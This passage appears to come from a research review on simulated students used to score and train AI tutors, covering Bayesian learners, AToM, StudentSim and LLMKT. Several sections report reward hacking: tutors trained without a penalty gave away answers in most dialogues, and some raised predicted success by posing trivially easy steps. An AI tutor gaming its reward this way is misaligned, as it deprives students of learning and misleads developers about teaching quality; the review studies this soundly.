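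A different problem arises when learners expect to be taught. A teacher and a learner could number all the concepts and all the examples, and agree that example 7 stands for concept 7. One example would then be enough to teach any concept, but only because they had agreed on a code. Researchers call this collusion, and there is no generally accepted definition of where it begins. Pedagogical inference can move toward collusion. With the categories A and B, a simulated student that reasons through many rounds would give a tutor almost full marks for teaching A by showing 1, although a strong-sampling student would only reach 0.67.

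### What developers supply by hand

Computers can update the probabilities and compare the scores, but people have to supply most of the rest. For a lesson on adding fractions, someone must write down the correct method and the wrong ones that pupils use, such as adding the numerators and adding the denominators, which turns 1/2 + 1/3 into 2/5. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses on the list, so the simulated student cannot make a mistake that the developer left out. The prior needs a probability for each method, and these probabilities should differ from pupil to pupil.

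Worked examples are easy to treat as evidence because a program can calculate their likelihoods by checking, for example, whether each method on the list gives 2/25 as the answer to 1/5 × 2/5.

Ordinary prose is much harder to score. Suppose the tutor says, "Remember that the bottom number tells you the size of the pieces." To update on this, the simulated student needs to know how likely the sentence would be if the correct method were right, and how likely if adding the bottom numbers were right. But the methods are rules for doing arithmetic and don't determine how likely anyone is to say a particular sentence. The sentence may also help without being evidence for one method over another. It might remind the pupil of a picture of a cake, or get them to consider a method they had forgotten, which amounts to adding a hypothesis. And two sentences with the same meaning would normally get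 the same likelihoods, even if a beginner could follow only one of them.

The learner could treat whatever the tutor says as true, but then the tutor could earn the maximum reward by announcing the answer. Zhu avoids this by limiting the teacher to examples, which also rules out most of what people mean by an explanation. A language model could instead estimate the likelihoods, but then the reward depends on that model's judgement of the text, and the Bayesian update only combines its estimates.

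A few systems can use words because they work in a very narrow subject. *WatChat* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024) presents systems that answer a programmer's question about why a program behaved unexpectedly. The method, which *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) describes, represents the programmer's understanding as a separate program whose bugs are the programmer's misconceptions. It searches for bugs that would have made the real result surprising, then generates an explanation that corrects them.

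Chandra and colleagues did this for two subjects: how JavaScript converts one type of data into another, and the version-control tool Git. WatChat's explanations shared key features with explanations that people had written, while those from a leading language model of the time did not. The comparison did not measure learning, so it is still an open question whether programmers learn more from WatChat's explanations.

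### A learner program that expects help

Ouyang and Frank turned their two learners, $L_0$ and $L_1$, into programs and tested both on examples that online workers had written to teach four rules about strings. The rules were three or more a's, exactly five digits, anything ending in s, and anything in square brackets. The workers saw each rule in plain English and got no bonus for being helpful. After dropping one participant, Ouyang and Frank had sets of 1 to 13 examples from 39 people.

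The sets had a clear structure. Ouyang and Frank grouped nearly identical strings and found an average of 3.27 groups per set, compared with about five if the strings had been shuffled between sets at random. In 102 of 130 groups, the first example fitted the rule. They also showed each set to ten other people and found that the examples generally worked.

The first program, $L_0$, assumes weak sampling. It initially assigns higher probability to shorter rules, then lowers a rule's probability for each example the rule would label differently. The size of this reduction is adjustable because people sometimes get labels wrong.

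The second program, $L_1$, starts with the same preference but treats the examples as chosen by the helpful teacher $T_1$, which here also favors sets that take less effort to give. Each extra example or character halves a set's probability before $\alpha$ sharpens the choice. $L_1$ then computes how likely $T_1$ would be to give these examples under each rule.

Doing this for every possible rule and set of examples would have taken far too much computation, so Ouyang and Frank gave the programs three rules to choose from in each case. When the correct rule was "five digits", the alternatives were "any five characters" and "any number of digits". They also limited $T_1$ to sets of examples that people had written, and collected new sets for the wrong rules.

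In most settings $L_1$ gave the right rule a higher probability than $L_0$ did. They tied only at $\alpha = 1$ and when the programs tolerated so many errors that the examples hardly affected them. In the case where $L_1$ reached 0.80, $L_0$ gave the right rule a probability of 0.25, less than the 0.33 it would have given by treating the three rules as equally likely. This low score makes the improvement look larger than it might have against a better baseline, but it also shows how much information weak sampling can waste when a person has chosen the examples carefully.

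The result is good evidence that a program can learn more from people if it assumes they are helpful. It is much weaker evidence that $L_1$ would make a good simulated pupil, because Ouyang and Frank didn't compare its beliefs with those of the people who saw the same examples. A few of those people concluded that the five digits had to be in increasing order, which neither program could do because that rule was not among its three options.

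### Working out what the student gets wrong

So far, the teacher has known the learner's prior. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) studies the case where the teacher has to work out the prior during the lesson. It introduces a set of tests called AdapT and a teaching program called AToM.

In each round, the teacher gives a question, the student guesses the answer, and the teacher reveals the correct one. AdapT has three tasks:

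| Task | What the student has to learn | Types of simulated student | Possible beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | How to add and multiply fractions | Uses the addition method for multiplication, or the multiplication method for addition | 9 |
| Verbs | Which past-tense ending an English verb takes | Four types, each unfamiliar with a different ending | Continuous, with 10,528 parameters |
| Functions | What a mystery function called "wug" does to a number | Wrong about which numbers it works on, or wrong about one constant in its formula | 4,158 |

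Ross and Andreas wrote the student types by hand. The types for fractions correspond to mistakes that earlier research had found in children. The students update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They are weak-sampling learners, meaning that they treat only the correct answers as evidence and ignore why the teacher picked those questions.

AToM alternates between diagnosing the student and choosing an example. It first finds the student type $t$ that best accounts for the guesses so far:

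$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \sum_i \log P(\text{guess}_i \mid \text{earlier examples}, \text{question}_i, t)$$

AToM then assumes that this student type is correct and picks the next example to maximize the student's belief in the truth. For instance, if a student answers 2/5 to 1/5 × 2/5, they have probably kept the denominator as they would in addition. AToM would then favor multiplication examples with matching denominators, where that mistake shows up most clearly.

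The functions task shows why the choice matters. Suppose wug is undefined for numbers greater than 2, but the student thinks it is undefined only for numbers greater than 4. Only 3 and 4 can reveal the mistake, and a teacher who picks numbers at random could take a long time to reach them.

With simulated students, AToM did almost as well as a teacher that knew the student's type from the start, and better than one that guessed a type at the start and never changed it. Ross and Andreas also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which beat random examples but did worse than AToM. At the end of the lesson, GPT-4 identified the student's type correctly in all the verb cases, 67% of the fraction cases and 53% of the function cases. Random guessing would be right half the time. In the functions task, its accuracy had fallen from 64% after ten rounds to that 53%. Several generations of models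 have since replaced this version, so these scores are of historical interest.

The human experiment used only the functions task. Participants had ten minutes with one of the teachers and could submit guesses about wug at any time. Ross and Andreas gave each participant a note from a "Dr. Smith" with one correct hint and one wrong one, to create a known misconception. They ran 110 sessions for each teacher.

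People taught by AToM or GPT-4 scored about a third higher than people who got random examples, and both differences were statistically significant. The whole benefit came from participants who were wrong about where wug was defined. For those with the wrong constant, neither teacher was significantly better than random examples.

AToM and GPT-4 did about equally well with people, although AToM had been clearly better with simulated students. GPT-4 identified the participant's misconception 53% of the time, compared with 71% for AToM, so better diagnosis doesn't explain why it caught up. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 benefited from its tendency to start with small numbers and work upwards. AToM started with larger numbers because they ruled out more of the wrong formulas. This suits a student who can check 4,158 formulas at once, but people find it easier to work out a formula from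 small numbers.

Used as a reward, this Bayesian student would have exaggerated AToM's advantage. A penalty for difficult arithmetic might have corrected the problem, but someone would first have had to realise that the difficulty mattered. Combining the two systems, with AToM diagnosing the student and GPT-4 choosing the examples, did no better than either one alone.

The human result is still encouraging for Bayesian teaching, but it has limits. Participants got their misconceptions from a note they had read minutes earlier, whose author admitted to being uncertain. A child who has added fractions wrongly for a year may be much harder to persuade. The participants also had some programming experience, which probably made them more comfortable with functions than most pupils are.

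### When the model of the other person is wrong

Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, measured how much a wrong model of the learner can harm teaching. Each simulated learner had to find the key to a door of a particular color in a grid of rooms and open that door, and it could see only a certain distance. The teacher watched the learner in a small grid, inferred its goal and how far it could see, and then chose a demonstration for a larger grid. The score was the learner's reward minus a penalty for the demonstration.

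One teacher knew exactly how the learners made decisions. Another assumed only that they headed efficiently for their goal once they knew where it was, and explored at random until then. The table gives average scores for the learners that could see the shortest distance.

| Teacher | After watching a full attempt | After watching ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of the learner's decisions | 0.64 | 0.39 |
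| Approximate model | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| No individual model, shows everything | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| No individual model, picks the demonstration with the best average score | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The approximate model was much better than no model when the teacher had observed the learner for a long time, but after only ten moves it was worse than treating every learner the same. In one case, a short-sighted learner whose goal was the purple door moved towards the yellow key while exploring, and the teacher with the approximate model inferred that its goal was the yellow door and that it could see the whole grid. Real tutors often have only a few answers from a new pupil, so the ten-move condition may be more relevant. But all the learners were programs, and the size of the effect could be very different with people.

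*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a more general result. The teacher is a person, and a robot tries to learn what the person wants by watching them. A literal person does what they want, while a pedagogic person acts to make their wishes clear. The robot can interpret either kind of person as literal or as pedagogic.

Suppose the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, and a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot sees the person walk on the pavement, a literal interpretation lowers its belief that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pedagogic interpretation lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass. That conclusion is far too strong if the person wasn't trying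 to teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one and is often worse. Let $H_0$ be the literal person and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to them. $H_1$ is a person who does at least as well as $H_0$ when paired with $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the robot that responds best to $H_1$. Ranked by the result that both of them want to maximise, the four pairings are:

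$$R_1 \text{ with } H_1 \;\ge\; R_0 \text{ with } H_1 \;\ge\; R_0 \text{ with } H_0 \;\ge\; R_1 \text{ with } H_0$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person, so swapping it for the other robot can't help. The middle step holds because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$ by definition. The last pairing occurs when the robot mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one, and the second pairing occurs when it mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one.

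With a tutor the roles are reversed, and the program teaches while the person interprets. A developer can choose how the tutor selects examples but not how pupils interpret them. In the ranking, $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with either kind of learner, which suggests that informative examples are a safe choice, provided the pedagogical learner knows how the teacher chooses. In the example with A and B, the tutor shows 1 because 3 is expensive. A pupil who knew this would learn nothing from the choice and keep the probability of B at 0.50. A pupil who doesn't know it expects a teacher of B to show 3, and so lowers the probability to 0.20. The robot makes the same mistake about the person on the pavement.

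Milli and Dragan then tested their robots on demonstrations from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points, and the robot had to work out which colors were safe from eight possibilities. In the literal condition, people played only for their own points. In the other condition, they knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score.

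As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant.

Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified. These results fit badly with Ouyang and Frank's finding that a program did better when it expected help. But the two studies used different tasks, and Ouyang and Frank built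 real people's examples into their model of the teacher, which may have prevented some of these errors.

The obvious remedy is a model that predicts people better. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior. It fitted the demonstrations far better, but the robot that used it was no more accurate. They also prove that a better prediction can make the inference worse. In their example there are two possible goals and one ambiguous action, which people took once for the first goal and twice for the second. One model matches how often people with each goal took each action, and on seeing the ambiguous action it considers the two goals equally likely. Another model overstates how often people with the second goal take that action. It predicts behavior less well, but it favors the second goal, which was right two times out of three. (It does better because both models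 start with equal priors, when the second goal was actually twice as common, and its error happens to compensate.)

AToM has the same problem when it infers a misconception from a pupil's answers. A student model that predicts answers more accurately could still be worse at identifying what the pupil has misunderstood. Ross and Andreas could check the diagnosis directly because they had planted the misconceptions, but a teacher with a new pupil usually has only the answers.

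## Scoring an explanation with a language-model student

Because a language-model student can read an explanation and reply, the developer doesn't have to turn prose into likelihoods, list the possible mistakes, or choose a prior. But the developer can no longer look up what the student believes, so the reward has to come from what the student says or does next, or from a prediction of that.

Researchers have built four kinds of language-model student.

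| Simulated student | What it reads | What it returns | Basis of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model told to play a student | A role and the dialogue so far | The student's next remark | Whether the student solves the problem, and how soon |
| A weaker model, left frozen | The problem and the finished dialogue | Several attempts at the problem | The share of attempts that are right |
| A model trained on real students' records | A student's profile, a wrong answer and the tutor's guidance | A revised answer | How much better the revised answer is |
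| A predictor | The dialogue, including the tutor's latest message | A probability | The chance that the student's next answer is right |

### A large model told to play a student

The quickest way to simulate a student is to describe one to a large model and ask it to answer in that role. In an early case that didn't use a role, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) optimised worksheets using a language model's judgments of how much pupils would learn from them. This can work for material that no program can mark, but the reward is an opinion about learning that is not checked against pupils' answers during optimisation.

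Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, used Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, as the student. The conversation ends when the student solves the problem or runs out of turns, with a maximum of 20. If $n$ is the turn on which the student succeeds and $N$ is the last turn allowed, the whole conversation is worth:

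$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \gamma^{\,n} & \text{if the student solves the problem} \\ -\gamma^{N} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives earlier success a larger reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, success on turn 3 earns 0.73 and success on turn 10 earns 0.35, while failure after 20 turns brings a penalty of only 0.12.

The tutor learns which teaching move to make, but not how to word it. Claude turns the conversation into 25 numbers that describe the student's state, such as whether the student has just asked a question. A small program uses these numbers to choose one of four moves (instruct, encourage, ask a question, or bring the student back to the subject), and a language model puts the move into words. The program learned from 3,000 invented conversations about a single problem on average speed. The simulated student solved the problem more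 often with this tutor than with one that only had a prompt.

Stating the answer is the easiest way to earn this reward, too. Restricting the tutor to four moves probably helps, but one of them is to instruct. Another problem is that one model wrote both sides of each training conversation, so the student's confusion may clear up when the script requires it.

The larger difficulty is that a model that can solve the problem has to pretend that it can't. According to Yang and colleagues, it may solve problems that are beyond the student it is playing, or it may overdo the mistakes and miss problems that the student would have got right. In one of their chess positions, three real players had made three different moves. GPT-5.4 had a summary of each player's recent record but predicted all three moves wrongly.

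### A weaker model, frozen and then tested

A small model has real difficulty with some problems, so it can act as the student without simulating that difficulty. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* uses Llama-3.1-8B as the student and keeps only problems that it can solve between 1% and 60% of the time without help. Of these, 10,000 are used for training and 500 for testing. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, talks with the student for up to 16 turns. The student opens with an attempt in about half of the dialogues, and the tutor speaks first in the rest.

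After the dialogue, the student tries the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is its solve rate. Another language model then judges the whole dialogue. One prompt asks it whether the tutor gave the answer away and another asks whether the tutor was helpful. Each prompt runs twice, and if any of the four verdicts is unfavourable, the tutor pays a penalty $\lambda$:

$$\text{reward} = \text{solve rate} - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every verdict is favourable} \\ \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

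The formula uses the student's solve rate after the dialogue, not how much it improved, but this doesn't affect training. The algorithm runs eight dialogues on each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The student's solve rate before the lesson is the same for all eight, so subtracting it wouldn't change how they compare.

The penalty $\lambda$ determines when answer handover earns a higher reward than teaching. A tutor that states the answer brings the solve rate close to 1 and so earns about $1 - \lambda$, while a tutor that teaches properly earns whatever solve rate it achieves. At $\lambda = 0.5$, handover therefore scores higher whenever proper teaching would leave the student below 50%, which probably happens often with problems this hard. At $\lambda = 1$ or more, handover never scores higher, as long as the judge detects it.

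The researchers trained a separate tutor at each setting. A different judge, Gemma3-27B, counted the handovers on the test problems. The last column shows a separate automatic score for teaching quality, which the researchers did not use in training.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with answer handover | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
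| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, for comparison | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in nine dialogues out of ten. A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of this and reduced the rise in solve rate by only about five points. Most of the giveaways may have been unnecessary, or the tutor may have switched to hints that revealed nearly as much. Tutors with low penalties did sometimes give such hints, reducing a problem to a fragment like "2+3=?". Above 0.5, there is still a trade-off between raising the solve rate and withholding the answer, but it is uneven. The tutor with a penalty of 1.25 did better than the one with a penalty of 1 on all three measures, so small differences between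 settings may be due to chance.

The judge's approval was not enough as a reward on its own. In a stricter version of the reward, a rejected dialogue earned a fixed penalty whatever the student scored, and the student's solve rate rose by 12.6 points. When the researchers removed the solve rate from this reward and kept only the judge's approval, the solve rate rose by 7.6 points, less than it had with the untrained tutor.

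LearnLM's row is a reason not to read the first column as a measure of learning. Google's teaching model hardly helped this simulated student, but in the UK classroom trial it helped real pupils more than static hints did. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests were very different and the model versions may have been too, but a developer who had only the simulated solve rate would have ranked LearnLM near the bottom.

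Llama struggles with maths in different ways than a child does. The researchers chose the problems based on what Llama gets wrong, so the tutor learns to help with Llama's mistakes. Some of these may come from losing track of a long calculation that a pupil with a pencil would finish. The researchers trained the tutor with only this one student and did not test it on real students, and they name both as limitations. The student is also frozen, so once the dialogue is gone, it is exactly as good at maths as it was before.

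### A model trained on real students' records

Yang and colleagues tried to train the simulated student to make real students' mistakes. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two stages, separately for chess, English writing and maths. The chess records came from the free playing site Lichess, the essays from an online English school, and the maths answers from the homework platform ASSISTments.

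The first stage trains the model on pooled records from many students, so that it can learn what they have in common. It used 100,000 records from 100 chess players, 7,800 from 200 English learners and 23,400 from 200 maths students. The second stage copies the model for each student and continues training the copy on that student's own records, which number 1,000 in chess, 73 in English and 153 in maths. For a maths student, the second stage updates the model only three times, so most of the finished simulator's behaviour must come from the pooled training.

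Pooling records improves prediction. For three chess players, Yang and colleagues replaced the pooled records with each player's own 1,000 records, repeated 100 times to keep the amount of training the same. The share of moves predicted correctly fell from 51% to 46%.

The chess reward depends on Stockfish's evaluations of the position after the player's original move, $q_{\text{old}}$, and after the simulator's revised one, $q_{\text{new}}$, both in hundredths of a pawn:

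$$\text{reward} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}}{500}\right)$$

The tanh function flattens for large values, so one very large improvement doesn't outweigh many ordinary ones. A gain of one pawn scores 0.20 and a gain of five scores 0.76. Yang and colleagues cap the difference at fifteen pawns, which scores 0.995. An illegal move scores −1. The checks on style and accuracy then scale the result.

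Yang and colleagues tested simulated versions of 30 chess players, 15 English learners and 15 maths students on records later than those used for training. Fidelity in chess is the share of positions where the simulator picks the player's actual move. In English, the simulator writes an essay on the same topic as the learner, and fidelity measures how closely its rates of different kinds of error match the learner's. In maths, the simulator has to pick the student's answer from a list that also contains other students' three most common answers. Responsiveness is the share of cases in which the simulator reaches the correct answer after reading guidance on a wrong one.

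| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

StudentSim scores highest in every comparison, but the fidelity results overstate its advantage. In chess, its prompt included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts what a human of a given rating will play. GPT-5.4 did not get this list and had to give its move without any reasoning. Maia2 scores 0.454 on its own, so StudentSim's gain over that score, to 0.515, is a fairer measure of what the new training added. This is still a real improvement, because the only information Maia2 uses about a player is their rating, so it can't distinguish two players with the same one.

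A worse problem with the maths score is that a program could beat StudentSim by ignoring the student and solving every problem correctly. Students answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly, so this program would have a fidelity of about 0.71, well above the 0.638 of StudentSim, which was trained on the students' mistakes. Reporting the score separately for the questions that students got wrong would fix this. Chess has much less of this problem because people rarely play like an engine. One player in the test set chose the engine's top move only a third of the time.

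There is also the question of whose records these are. The 15 English learners had written 92 essays each on average, while the median learner in the collection wrote three. For a typical learner there would be little to train on, and the simulator would be close to the pooled model. (When Yang and colleagues went on to train a chess tutor, they used the pooled model as its student.)

### Is the student too easy to teach?

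The responsiveness score compares the simulator's revised answer with the correct answer, not with the real student's answer after the same guidance. In chess and maths, no real student saw the guidance, because language models wrote it afterwards from the student's mistake and the known solution. Real teachers wrote the English corrections, but the score still compares the simulator's revision with the teacher's correction rather than with the learner's next attempt.

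The training has the same gap. Each guidance record pairs a wrong answer and some advice with the right answer, so the simulator learns that students who receive advice go on to get the answer right. A small share of these records is enough to teach it this. In one set of chess runs, responsiveness was 0.17 with no guidance records in the pooled training data and 0.83 when they made up only 2.5% of it. A score of 0.9 therefore shows only that the simulator has learned the pattern in its training data, which may not match how students behave.

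A program could also get a high score without reading the guidance. Stockfish would score 1.0 in chess, since the target is Stockfish's own best move. In maths, the program that solves every problem correctly would beat StudentSim on responsiveness as well as on fidelity. The score doesn't measure whether the student responds differently to good and bad guidance, because all the guidance in the test is meant to lead to the right answer.

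The tutor's wording affects how often StudentSim corrects a mistake, and in a sensible direction. It corrected 99.6% of chess moves when the tutor explained the mistake and usually named a better move, but 76% when the tutor only asked questions. In maths the figures were 99% and 88%. We don't know whether a club player who had just blundered would find the right move 76% of the time from leading questions alone, but that rate seems high.

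Yang and colleagues defend marking the simulated student against the correct answer by comparing it to dynamic assessment, a form of educational testing that measures what learners can do with help and also marks them against the correct answer. They add that collecting real students' replies to every piece of guidance would be very expensive, and that rewarding a tutor requires a student who responds to good guidance. They accept that they would need controlled studies with real students to find out how closely the simulator matches an individual's actual response.

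The expense is real, but the analogy with testing doesn't hold. A pupil's score with help measures something about that pupil, while a simulator's score has to be compared with what the pupil would have scored. If the pupil would have scored 40%, a simulator that scores 40% is better than one that scores 90%, yet the responsiveness measure ranks it lower.

A simulated student that is too easy to teach gives good and bad explanations similar scores. Suppose a clear explanation would lead 60% of real pupils to the right answer and a vague one 20%, while the simulator answers correctly 95% of the time after the clear explanation and 90% after the vague one. If the clear explanation loses 0.1 for being longer, it still scores higher with real pupils, 0.50 to 0.20. With the simulator it scores lower, 0.85 to 0.90, so training would favour the vague one.

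Yang and colleagues found that they could adjust how well the simulator responds to a particular kind of guidance by changing how often that kind appears in training. They suggest using this to build a simulated student that tends to ignore questions. This would be useful, but someone would need data from real students to know how often each kind of guidance should appear.

### A predictor of the next answer

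In the fourth design, from *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, a model called LLMKT estimates the probability that the student's next reply will be correct, without generating the reply. It bases the estimate on the conversation, the tutor's next message and a list of the skills involved. The idea comes from knowledge tracing, which older teaching software used to predict from a pupil's record whether they would get the next exercise right. LLMKT's predictions are fairly good. Given one reply that turned out correct and one that didn't, it assigns the correct one a higher probability of being correct 76% of the time.

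The researchers collected four candidate messages for each point in a conversation. One came from the human tutor, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller models. GPT-4o also marked every candidate out of ten for accuracy, for moving the student forward and for the quality of its guidance. The final score mixes the predicted correctness $y$ with this mark $r$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda) r$$

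Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight, not a penalty, and the main experiment set it to 0.5. Whenever two candidates' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers recorded which candidate was better, giving 9,662 pairs. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's messages. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better message in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. The scores are fixed before this training begins, so the tutor can't keep trying new messages on the predictor until it finds one that the predictor scores too highly.

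In one test conversation, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has mistaken the $60 of sales for profit. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries cost money and told the student to try again. LLMKT predicted a 33% chance of a correct answer after that reply. GPT-4o instead worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the predicted chance was 59%. The newly trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance was 84%. GPT-4o graded both of the last two replies ten, so their scores are 0.795 and 0.92, a large enough gap to count as a preference.

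The researchers found that the trained tutor raised the student's predicted chance of success mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. LLMKT predicts success on whatever the tutor asks next, not on the original problem, so a tutor can raise the score by asking an easier question. This is often good teaching, since many tutors break a problem into steps for a struggling pupil. But the predictor can't distinguish a useful step from one so small that the tutor has done all the thinking, and only GPT-4o's mark discourages steps that small.

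Over the whole test set, the average predicted chance of a correct reply was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. The trained tutor's mark, 9.37, was almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. Raising $\lambda$ generally increased the predicted chance and lowered the marks, although going from 0.75 to 1 did not increase the predicted chance further.

Neither result is strong evidence about real students. The conversations came from MathDial, in which people hired online played the tutors and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, played the students. LLMKT had therefore learned to predict when GPT-3.5 would get something right. It had also learned from messages that human tutors chose for a particular student. If tutors tend to save their easiest questions for students who are badly lost, LLMKT will underestimate how much an easy question helps.

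The researchers asked two university students to rank the messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average, the students ranked the trained tutor's messages highest. But their agreement with each other was only 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement, and their agreement with LLMKT was 0.08. People with no special training could not reliably judge which message would work, so their rankings can't confirm that LLMKT's predictions are reliable.

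### The assumption nobody chose

None of these four designs specifies a sampling assumption. Unlike a Bayesian student, a language-model student has no line of code that sets one, so the tutor trains against whatever assumption is implicit in the model.

A language model shown the example 1 and asked to choose between the categories A = {1, 2} and B = {1, 2, 3, 4} would give an answer. Using that answer as a reward would favour some examples over others, but nobody decided what the answer should be, and it could change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

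In StudentSim, some of the assumption comes from how Yang and colleagues built the records. Guidance in maths appears only after a wrong answer, so the simulator can learn that any message from the tutor means its answer was wrong. With four options, ruling out that answer raises the odds of a blind guess from one in four to one in three, without using anything in the explanation. This is close to a pedagogical inference, since it relies on the tutor's decision to speak. Real pupils may well do the same when a teacher asks "Are you sure?", but a teacher can also ask that about correct answers. A simulator trained without such cases gives the tutor credit just for expressing doubt.

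LLMKT is even further from having a sampling assumption, because it has no hypotheses for the examples to support. It can capture that a certain kind of message tends to come before a correct reply, but it can't represent a student who concludes that a method has no exceptions because the tutor didn't mention any.

The student's inference about why the tutor chose a particular example probably makes little difference when the tutor is pointing out an arithmetic slip, but it may determine which rule the student learns when the tutor teaches a rule by showing three cases. The tests in these designs would mostly miss this difference because they check one answer to one problem, not what else the student inferred.

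A developer could use the prompt to tell the simulated student whether the tutor chose the examples to help or a computer drew them at random. In Shafto and colleagues' card game, people adjusted their conclusions to this kind of information. A language model might ignore it or follow it more consistently than any pupil would. In either case, the tutor would earn its reward for different examples than it would with people.

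## Whether language-model learners share human sampling assumptions

Since 2023, several groups have tested what language models assume about their examples by giving them the same tasks that psychologists give people. The models often generalised differently from people, some too broadly and some too narrowly. Almost all of these experiments used examples that no teacher had chosen.

### The number game

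Much of the evidence comes from the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999. A computer program follows a hidden rule to produce numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few of them and judges whether the program would also produce another number. If it has produced 93, 43, 83 and 53, the rule could be "odd numbers" or "numbers ending in 3", and people strongly favour the second. Fifty of the numbers are odd and only ten end in 3, so under strong sampling each example multiplies the odds on the narrower rule by five, and four examples multiply them by 625.

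Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave this game to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B v0.3). They used a list of 33 possible rules and kept the 146 sets of examples that fitted at least two of them. The human answers came from an earlier study of 606 people. The researchers also made a version, which no people played, with 181 sets of well-known cities and 18 categories, such as cities in Europe. If the program produces Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, the model has to say whether it would also produce Tokyo.

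For each set, they compared the model's yes and no answers with every rule that fitted the examples. The F1 score measures how closely the answers match a rule:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{numbers that follow the rule and got a yes}}{\text{numbers that got a yes} + \text{numbers that follow the rule}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model answered yes for exactly the numbers that follow the rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues reported how often the narrowest fitting rule scored highest, and its score. If a learner follows the size principle, both the frequency and the score should rise as it sees more examples.

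Both measures rose for people. When given only the question, most models showed no such rise and did no better than a program that answers at random or always says yes. GPT-4o improved slightly when given three or four examples.

This doesn't settle what the models assume about sampling, because they answered yes far too often. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. Suppose a model answers yes to 85 of the 100 numbers, including every odd one. It scores 0.74 for "odd numbers" and only 0.21 for "numbers ending in 3", even if it would choose the narrower rule when given just those two options. A habit of answering yes therefore looks much like weak sampling on this measure.

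### Why the prompt changes the result

The models did better when the prompt listed the properties of each number. For example, one prompt included the facts that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2, among other things, with similar lists for 96 and 49. It then asked whether a program that had produced 64 and 96 would also produce 49. With these lists, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. The other models improved less consistently. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved more on cities than on numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

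In another version, the prompt included two worked answers that each named a rule, such as "divisible by 3", before applying it. These examples were enough for GPT-4o but made little difference for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on numbers.

Lack of knowledge about the properties was not the models' main problem. GPT-4o scored 0.98 when asked directly whether numbers had the properties, and all five models scored at least 0.81 on the properties of cities. Padmanabhan and colleagues found no relation between a model's knowledge of the properties and its sensitivity to the size principle. They conclude that the models need explicit access to the possible rules, which a Bayesian learner has from the start.

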